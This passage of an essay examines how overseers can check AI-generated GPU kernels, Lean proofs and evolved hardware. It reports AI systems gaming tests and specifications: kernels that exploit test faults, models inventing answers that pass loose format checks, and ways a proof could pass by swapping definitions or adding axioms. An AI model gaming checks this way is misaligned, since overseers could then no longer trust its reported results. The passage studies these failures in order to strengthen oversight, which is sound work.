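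The check assumes a particular method of calculation, and a cleverer method may need fewer operations. The kernel that skips the zeros in a diagonal matrix does about 17 million multiplications at this size instead of 137 billion operations, so it could legitimately beat a limit calculated for the full multiplication. Mathematicians have also known since 1969 how to multiply general matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method. A result below 0.138 milliseconds is still almost certainly an error, but an overseer should ask which method produced it before rejecting it.

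The larger weakness is that passing the check is weak evidence that a kernel is sound, because most cheats run slower than the limit. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the estimated limit, but this caught few of the kernels that a language-model reviewer classed as gaming. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that skips half the work and finishes in 3 milliseconds looks like a respectable improvement.

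### Why the best result deserves the most doubt

People pay most attention to the top of a ranking, which is where errors collect. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) analysed why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

Suppose that three options are all worth exactly 0, and that someone estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of the three will average about 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 100 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, because the largest error tends to grow as more options are compared. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one believed beforehand, which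 moves extreme estimates towards ordinary values, and moves them further when the measurements are noisier.

Measuring the winner again removes this kind of luck, because nobody chose it for its score on the new measurement, but it doesn't fix a fault in the test. A kernel that returns PyTorch's leftover answer can do so every time the same script runs, and a search is quite likely to find one. If 1% of candidates exploit a fault, a search through 100 independent candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one exploit (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If exploits also score higher than legitimate kernels, the winner will be an exploit 63% of the time.

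The size of the claimed gain is also evidence of whether the measurement is sound. Imagine 1,000 kernels that have passed a test, of which 900 were measured soundly and 100 were not. Engineers have already worked hard on the programs these kernels replace, so large gains are rare among the 900, whereas a faulty measurement can produce almost any number. The figures below are invented.

| Claimed speedup | Sound measurements | Faulty measurements | Chance of a fault |
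|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 times | 810 | 40 | about 5% |
| 2 to 10 times | 89 | 30 | about 25% |
| Over 10 times | 1 | 30 | about 97% |

Before looking at the speedup, the overseer should put the chance of a fault at 10%. A modest claimed speedup halves that chance, and a claim of more than 10 times makes a fault nearly certain. Suppose the overseer then runs a check that catches 90% of faulty kernels and never rejects a sound one. Of the 31 kernels with the largest claims, three faulty ones and one sound one would pass, so a kernel that passed would still have a 75% chance of being faulty. Among kernels with modest claims, that chance would be about 0.5%. A check that is good enough for a small claimed speedup can therefore be far too weak for a very large one.

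These results depend on how rare large gains are. If nobody had tried to speed up the original programs, a tenfold improvement might be routine, and the overseer should put many more sound kernels in the bottom row.

An average speedup can hide the problem. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to write faster GPU code, reports an average speedup of 3.85 times on the H100 but a median of 1.32. The average depends heavily on a few very large gains. These may be legitimate, but overseers should check them first.

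### How often AI systems game coding tasks

The rates in recent studies are high, although the studies count different things.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures gaming by comparing AI agents' scores on evaluations they could optimise against with their scores on hidden ones. It covers thousands of runs with three leading models and five agent designs. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the score rose on the visible evaluations without rising on the hidden ones. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The rate rose with longer searches, as the argument about selection predicts, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

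The study calls all of this reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary overfitting. In Sakana's follow-up study, some kernels lost much of their advantage on inputs of a different size because the system had tuned them for one size. That isn't cheating, and such a kernel would suit a user who only needs that size, but an overseer who approved it as a general improvement would be mistaken.

The researchers also tried having the agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. In some cases this cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes increased the gaming.

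Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether models would exploit a flaw that they had a fair chance of noticing. Three of the eight settings in their May 2026 evaluation suite involve coding. In two of these, a model must solve a programming problem, which is easy in one setting and hard in the other, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer. The model gets three attempts, sees which tests it failed, and may withdraw instead of submitting code. It games the specification if its program passes every test, including the wrong one. In the third setting, the model must complete a series of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. It games the specification here if it invents an answer that passes a loose format check and doesn't mention that the description is missing.

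All the leading models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Reasoning training raised gaming rates by an average of 301% in coding and 43% in the other settings. The researchers suggest that the increase was larger in coding because much of the training consists of coding problems. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or letting them withdraw, reduced gaming but did not end it. The suite covers models from 2025, but the CheatBench results for newer models give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

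Hari and colleagues measured how far gaming distorts reported progress. GPT-5.2, working in a simplified programming language they had designed for kernels, appeared to write code 5.34 times as fast as PyTorch's. After they removed suspect kernels, the figure fell to 2.85. The stronger models gamed more, and after an agent found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to include it. The researchers also reran a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, with instructions not to game the benchmark. The number of gaming attempts fell in two set-ups and rose in two others, in one of those from 50 to 95.

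Many faulty kernels contain ordinary bugs, with no sign of a deliberate shortcut. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system's tests had accepted. The usual test runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one size and accepts any output close enough to the reference. Shrestha applied twelve stricter checks, such as whether a kernel still works on inputs of another size and whether it gives the same output when run again on the same input. He found that 39.5% of the kernels were broken in ways that rounding could not explain.

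These figures make it hard to defend approving an AI-written optimisation on the grounds that it passed the tests the AI was working against, though none of them is the probability that a given proposal is bad.

### AlphaEvolve's smaller, sounder gains

AI systems also produce real improvements in this field. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) describes how Kamahori, Gao and colleagues won one track of a kernel-writing contest that drew 245 submissions. AI agents wrote every line of their code.

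The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its method is close to Sakana's. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports several improvements to Google's own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another rule, for dividing up large matrix multiplications, made the kernels that do this 23% faster on average and shortened the training of Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by about 32%.

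These gains are valuable because Google operates on a large scale, but none is close to a factor of ten. An overseer should expect improvements of about this size in software that experts have already tuned.

Google also tested the changes separately from the search's own scoring. AlphaEvolve developed the job-assignment rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Engineers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, put it into service, and confirmed the simulated gain with measurements from the real machines. For the matrix rule, they collected input sizes from users, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. Human experts confirmed that the final attention kernel was correct for all possible inputs. Everyone who did this checking worked for Google, so outsiders have to take the internal results largely on trust. But a bad rule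 would have harmed Google itself, so it had a strong reason to check properly.

For job assignment, Google had an alternative based on deep reinforcement learning, which would have left the decisions to a neural network. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule partly because the rule performed better, and partly because engineers can read code, predict what it will do, and repair and deploy it more easily. The rule fits in a few lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

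−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*),

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* equals *m*, so they favour machines where the job would use up processing capacity and memory in equal proportion. This makes sense, because a machine that has run out of memory cannot use its spare processors.

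An engineer can work this out in a few minutes and can also see where the rule might fail, such as on a job that needs almost no memory, which makes *c*/*m* enormous. An overseer could have judged a neural network with the same average performance only by its record. Reading the code helps much less when the program is long, as it was for the softmax kernel, which had pages of unused calculation. An overseer who wants to rely on reading the code should ask the AI for a short program, and may reasonably accept one that is slightly slower.

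## Proofs that a computer accepts and no person has read

An engineer can read AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in a few minutes, but nobody will read a 17-million-line mathematical proof. An overseer can still check a proof far more thoroughly than the usual tests check a GPU kernel. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, down to the basic rules of logic.

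A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, a few standard axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant, so someone still has to judge that.

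In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

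An AI would fail to prove this faulty statement, and the failure might lead someone to check the wording. An overseer should worry more about mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove, because then the AI succeeds, the kernel correctly accepts the proof, and nothing looks wrong.

### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers and had been open for about 30 years.

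Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records the discussion among Lean users. Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got too excited. Less than three hours later, Bloom explained that the problem had two versions. Erdős and three co-authors had published the harder one in 1996. In two collections from 1997, Erdős left out a condition, which made the problem much easier, and Aristotle proved this version. Bloom thought it was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it.

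Aristotle solved a problem that Erdős did pose in print, so it had not cheated. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the 1996 question still appears to be open.

### DeepMind's survey of 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how often this happens. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, not Lean, and used an AI verifier to discard weak attempts. Mathematicians examined the remaining 212 answers and could mark 200 of them definitely right or wrong.

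| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

If Aletheia had written these answers in Lean, a proof checker could have removed the 137 flawed ones, but only about one in five of the remaining 63 would have answered the intended question.

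Most of the 50 misses occurred because Aletheia misread technical terms. Bloom's site defines its terms, but the researchers had not given Aletheia these definitions. Words such as "convolution" and "completeness" have several accepted meanings in mathematics, and Aletheia often chose the wrong one. In other cases the problem statement was faulty because the website or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then told the researchers that Erdős's wording was wrong.

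These answers count as specification gaming in the broad sense, but nothing in the paper suggests that Aletheia recognised the intended question and chose an easier one. Giving the agent the site's definitions would probably prevent many of the misreadings, but would do little to stop an agent looking for loopholes.

Selection makes the problem worse, as it does with GPU kernels. Suppose that 50 of the 700 statements allow an easy reading, and that the AI solves all of those but only 2% of the other 650. It would then give 63 correct answers, 50 of them to the wrong question, even though only 7% of the statements were faulty. These rates are invented but happen to reproduce the survey's totals. The harder the real problems are for the AI, the larger the share of its successes that come from faulty statements.

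The slowest part of the experts' work was finding out whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it, rather than checking that it was correct. Eight of the 13 good answers were already in the literature. The other five seemed new, but the researchers thought none deserved its own research paper.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. The hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes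 up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contains no comments and that Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge said openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

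Eight days earlier, Buzzard's post had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this one. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four about a day after the release, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

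### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis reads as follows.

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The exception for −2(*n* + 1) removes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no finite value at *s* = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too. A mathematician can confirm in a minute or two that this is Riemann's conjecture, provided Mathlib defines ζ correctly.

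There are good reasons to think the library states the hypothesis correctly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described this part of the library before anyone had a proof of the hypothesis, so they could not have shaped the statement to fit one. They also used the library's theory of zeta and related functions to prove a nineteenth-century theorem of Dirichlet about primes. A seriously wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that proof.

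A further check avoids the definition of ζ altogether. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5040,

σ(*n*) < *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and *e*^γ is about 1.78. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality in Lean. Anyone who suspects a subtle error in Mathlib's zeta function can read this statement instead, since it needs only divisors and logarithms.

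Many theorems are much harder to state in Lean. Buzzard mentions a statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it.

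That evidence rules out only one kind of mistake. If a definition wrongly left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could succeed. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove, so an overseer has to look hardest for mistakes of this second kind.

Sometimes the formal statement is not meant to be the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily assume that the code stated its main theorem.

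### Does the code compile?

Compiling means running Lean on every file to see whether it accepts them all. Very large proofs require powerful computers to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

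*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his logs so that others could repeat the work. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

### Does it prove that statement?

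A file can compile even if its theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" states something else. For example, an AI could replace the zeta function with a function that is never zero. The claim that all its zeros lie on a certain line would then be true because there are none. An AI could also add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one step.

To rule this out, Lean users wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and uses nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

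These checks greatly reduce how much a person has to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, including a generalisation to related functions, and the others only support it.

### Does it depend on a bug in the checker?

This last worry had become a practical one a few months earlier, in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. A recent version of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language, also accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel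 Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that nanoda's had already been fixed in a newer version.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura, Lean's creator, replies in effect that independent checking still helps, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that people must use current versions. Both points seem fair. How much a second checker adds depends on how different it is from the first. A third program, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of Lean's design and contained the same bug.

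Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with a proof of their reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Its developers proved that, if standard set theory is consistent, its checking method cannot accept a contradiction. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still introduce errors, so they also wrote a version called con-ron in another programming language.

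According to the joint statement, Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. They worked from an exported data file, so hidden code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them. The checks did not take long on Sutherland's machines, where nanoda needed 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three.

Claude wrote most of the Riemann proof and, under close human supervision, also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. An overseer should be wary of a checker built by the same AI that made the proposal. Lean's kernel and nanoda also accepted this proof, so the result doesn't depend on con-leche alone. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. His role makes him well placed to know, though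 he might not hear of every attempt.

Some runs took longer than a day. Lean's kernel accepted every file separately on November 20, but Maier reports that its check of the single exported proof was still running on the morning of November 22. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version passed the full comparison and all six kernels the next day, after a five-hour run.

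### Should acceptance wait for understanding?

Many mathematicians were ready to accept the proof at once. Maier quotes Sutherland as telling *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report predicting that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it.

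Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, sets a higher standard in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), written about OpenAI's results a week before Alpöge's announcement. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority. He holds that he does not *know* a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

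By that standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use, since they rely on authors and referees for results outside their own field. A proof isn't safer because people can read it, either. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models.

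Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check need not show that the written proof is correct. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A mismatch between the written and Lean proofs is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to approve the written argument, perhaps to reuse its method. It matters much less to someone who only needs the theorem and can read its formal statement. Alpöge published no written proof, so this kind of mismatch could not arise.

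Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Many colleagues were uneasy, even after Georges Gonthier verified the theorem in a proof checker in 2004. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had a similar history. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, according to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. After years of work, the journal's referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to verify the whole proof formally, which finished in 2014.

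In both cases people understood the overall strategy from the start but waited a long time for a complete check. With the Riemann hypothesis, the complete check came first. The older cases suggest that mathematicians can come to accept a proof with parts that nobody has read, but they don't show how well mathematics works when nobody can yet explain the main argument.

Whether an overseer should approve a proof that no person has read depends on what the approval is for. Someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof only needs to know that it is true, and once a computer has accepted the proof, a readable account would add very little certainty. A journal or a university department may reasonably want a readable account as well, because part of its job is to spread understanding.

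### What the short statement replaces

An overseer usually asks why a strange proposal works because it might fail in an untested situation. Such a failure is very unlikely with a proof that a checker has accepted, because the checker examines every step and the theorem covers every case. A theorem also has no side effects. Nothing hidden in the 17 million lines can make a true statement false, whereas a GPU program can give the right answers and still contain harmful code. Success in Go is defined just as exactly, but AlphaGo's overseers would have had to judge move 37 before the game was over.

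So the overseer can carefully read the statement instead of having the proof explained, if the statement is short and people other than the prover have checked it. The readers must also know what the question was for, as Erdős 124 shows. The formal statement of that problem matched a published version, and Bloom recognized it as the easier version only because he knew the problem's history.

The checker confirms that the hypothesis is true but does not give mathematicians the ideas that would help them prove other things. They cannot yet say which parts of the argument are essential or how far the method extends. The formal proof covers one generalisation, to Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not the broader families of functions for which mathematicians expect similar results. No proof checker can show how much of an argument is new, and Feng and colleagues warn that an AI may reproduce ideas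 from its training data without credit.

People are trying to recover an explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. Its November 22 draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

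## Antennas, circuits and chips that no engineer would have drawn

A theorem covers every case in its statement, but a piece of hardware works only under some range of conditions, and nobody can test them all. Engineers keep that range wide by using familiar parts in familiar ways. An automated search keeps any design that scores well, so the overseer has to find out how much an unfamiliar design's success depends on the conditions in which it was scored.

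The three older designs below came from *genetic algorithms*, programs that start with random designs, score them, and make each new generation by mixing and slightly altering the better ones. All three designs looked absurd to experts, but only one was fit for use outside the laboratory.

### The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites, each weighing about 25 kilograms, to study Earth's magnetic field. The satellites carried computer-designed antennas that SpaceNews compared to bent paperclips.

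*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version. The mission's engineers had set written requirements. One was for *gain*, which is the antenna's signal strength in a given direction compared with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The gain had to be at least 0 decibels, meaning at least equal to the ideal antenna's, at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. Another requirement limited how much of the signal could bounce back where the antenna joins its cable. At the transmitting frequency, the limit works out at less than 1% of the power.

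Each candidate was a short list of commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The commands built one arm, and the software made three more copies of it around the axis. A standard simulator then calculated how the antenna would radiate, and the search tried to make this score as low as possible:

*F* = *V* × (1 + 0.1 Σ max(0, 0.5 − *g*)) × (1 + 0.1*n*).

*V* rises with the reflected signal. The sum runs over directions spaced 5 degrees apart, *g* is the gain in each direction, and *n* is the number of directions in which the gain is zero or less. If an antenna had a gain of −0.5 in ten directions and a good gain everywhere else, both brackets would double, so its score would be four times as bad as that of an antenna with a good gain everywhere.

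The researchers expected the simulator to be slightly wrong and allowed for it. They aimed for a gain of 0.5 when the mission required only 0. They also had the software simulate each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and count only the worst result. A shape that worked only when built perfectly would have scored badly. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

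The simulator treated the satellite's surface as an infinite metal plate to save computing time. The researchers simulated the promising designs again on a plate of the satellite's real shape and size, built the best two, and tested them at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber with walls that absorb radio waves. The antenna they report on met the gain requirement. Its reflected signal was slightly over the limit, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They call the antenna fully compliant, which slightly overstates the result because they relied on a prediction for the reflected signal.

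An antenna must also pass flight-qualification tests before launch. Lohn and colleagues don't list them, but such tests usually include shaking the hardware as hard as a rocket would, and heating and cooling it in a vacuum. The first antenna was still in qualification when NASA changed the satellites' orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the mission now also needed some signal within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis, including directly along the axis, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna sends none. They switched to a single arm, rewrote part of the score and had a new prototype within a month. They also ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to build precisely enough. The new antenna passed its measurements in the chamber, and NASA Tech Briefs reports that engineers built flight-qualified copies and installed them on the satellites. The mission ran for its planned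 90 days.

NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, while a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the contractor, with the mission managers' agreement, had concentrated on strong signals at low angles to the horizon. But the evolved antenna clearly worked, and it took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's.

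Nobody seems to have explained why each bend in the antenna was where it was, and an explanation would probably have added little. The physics of radio waves around a wire is well understood, the mission's requirements were written down, and engineers can measure an antenna thoroughly without launching it.

### A tone detector that used its chip's quirks

The search for the ST5 antenna ran in a simulator, but Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite (Thompson, 1997, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

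An engineer would distinguish the tones with a clock or a few components that set a timescale, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and each cell passed on a signal in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson's software loaded each candidate onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. After two to three weeks and about 4,000 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see.

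He then tried to find out how. He fixed the output of as many cells as he could without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of those 32 had no chain of connections to the output, yet fixing one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers use each cell as a switch that is either on or off and try to prevent effects like these, but the score did not penalise circuits for using them.

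Thompson then changed the conditions. The circuit had evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and it worked throughout that range. When he heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. He also loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the same population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. Thompson expected trouble on a second chip but didn't try one in this paper, although retellings often say the circuit failed on one.

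The circuit did tell the two tones apart, so it wasn't a cheat. It also gave a steady output for tones it hadn't been exposed to before, as long as they were above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. An overseer could reasonably have approved it for use in that corner of that chip, in a room at a steady temperature, but should not have approved it as a design for a factory to copy.

### An oscillator that was a radio

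*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a much clearer failure. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. His search could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through a board of programmable switches. As with Thompson's circuit, a computer scored each candidate by measuring the physical hardware.

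Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, which failed because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. So he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of his 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers viewed them on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. Popov and colleagues later took a similar step, with a similar result, when they rewarded their robot arm for grasping the Lego brick.

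These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Strips of metal on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring equipment sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and over such a short time the stray signals were steady enough to pass for an oscillation. The output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits also rose when somebody brought a hand close to them.

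A circuit like this works as an oscillator only near the right computers. The oscilloscope served as what this report calls a held-out test. It revealed the problem because it showed the whole waveform, which the score had reduced to a few numbers.

Even measuring a circuit with an oscilloscope could be misleading. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after a restart, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order.

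The genuine oscillators were fragile too. When the researchers replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency shifted by as much as 30%. The circuits were meant to be accurate to 1%, so copies could not be relied on to work.

### Wireless chips that work for unknown reasons

Recent searches use much better simulators and often a neural network. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, used deep learning to design parts of wireless chips such as antennas, filters and signal splitters. These parts are patterns of metal whose shape determines how they pass on or radiate a signal. Simulating one pattern in full is slow, so the team trained a network to predict the result and had an evolutionary algorithm test shapes using those predictions. This cut design time to minutes.

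The chip patterns look random. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta as saying that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The team built a handful of the designs and they worked, which is good evidence that the method can produce sound chips. But an overseer can't tell from so few successes how often the method produces bad ones.

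Using a network in place of a simulator adds a source of error. The network's predictions may differ from the simulator's, and the simulator's may differ from how the finished chip behaves. The first difference is easy to check, because engineers can usually run a full simulation of the chosen design even when simulating every candidate is impractical.

Others have had similar results since. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes radio chips designed by a student's algorithm that, unlike most AI chip-design tools, does not learn from existing designs. Hashemi, the student's professor, has designed such chips for nearly 30 years and says he cannot explain why the algorithm's chips are better than his own. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025)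 announced a $10 million project led by Sengupta to automate this kind of design.

The Princeton chips are more like the ST5 antenna than like Thompson's circuit. They are unusual in the shape of their metal, which a factory can reproduce, whereas Thompson's circuit relied on tiny electrical effects that vary from one patch of silicon to the next. An overseer can therefore expect a second copy of a Princeton chip to behave like the first, but should still test one, because a complicated pattern might be unusually sensitive to small manufacturing errors.

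### Gravitational-wave detectors that nobody can try out

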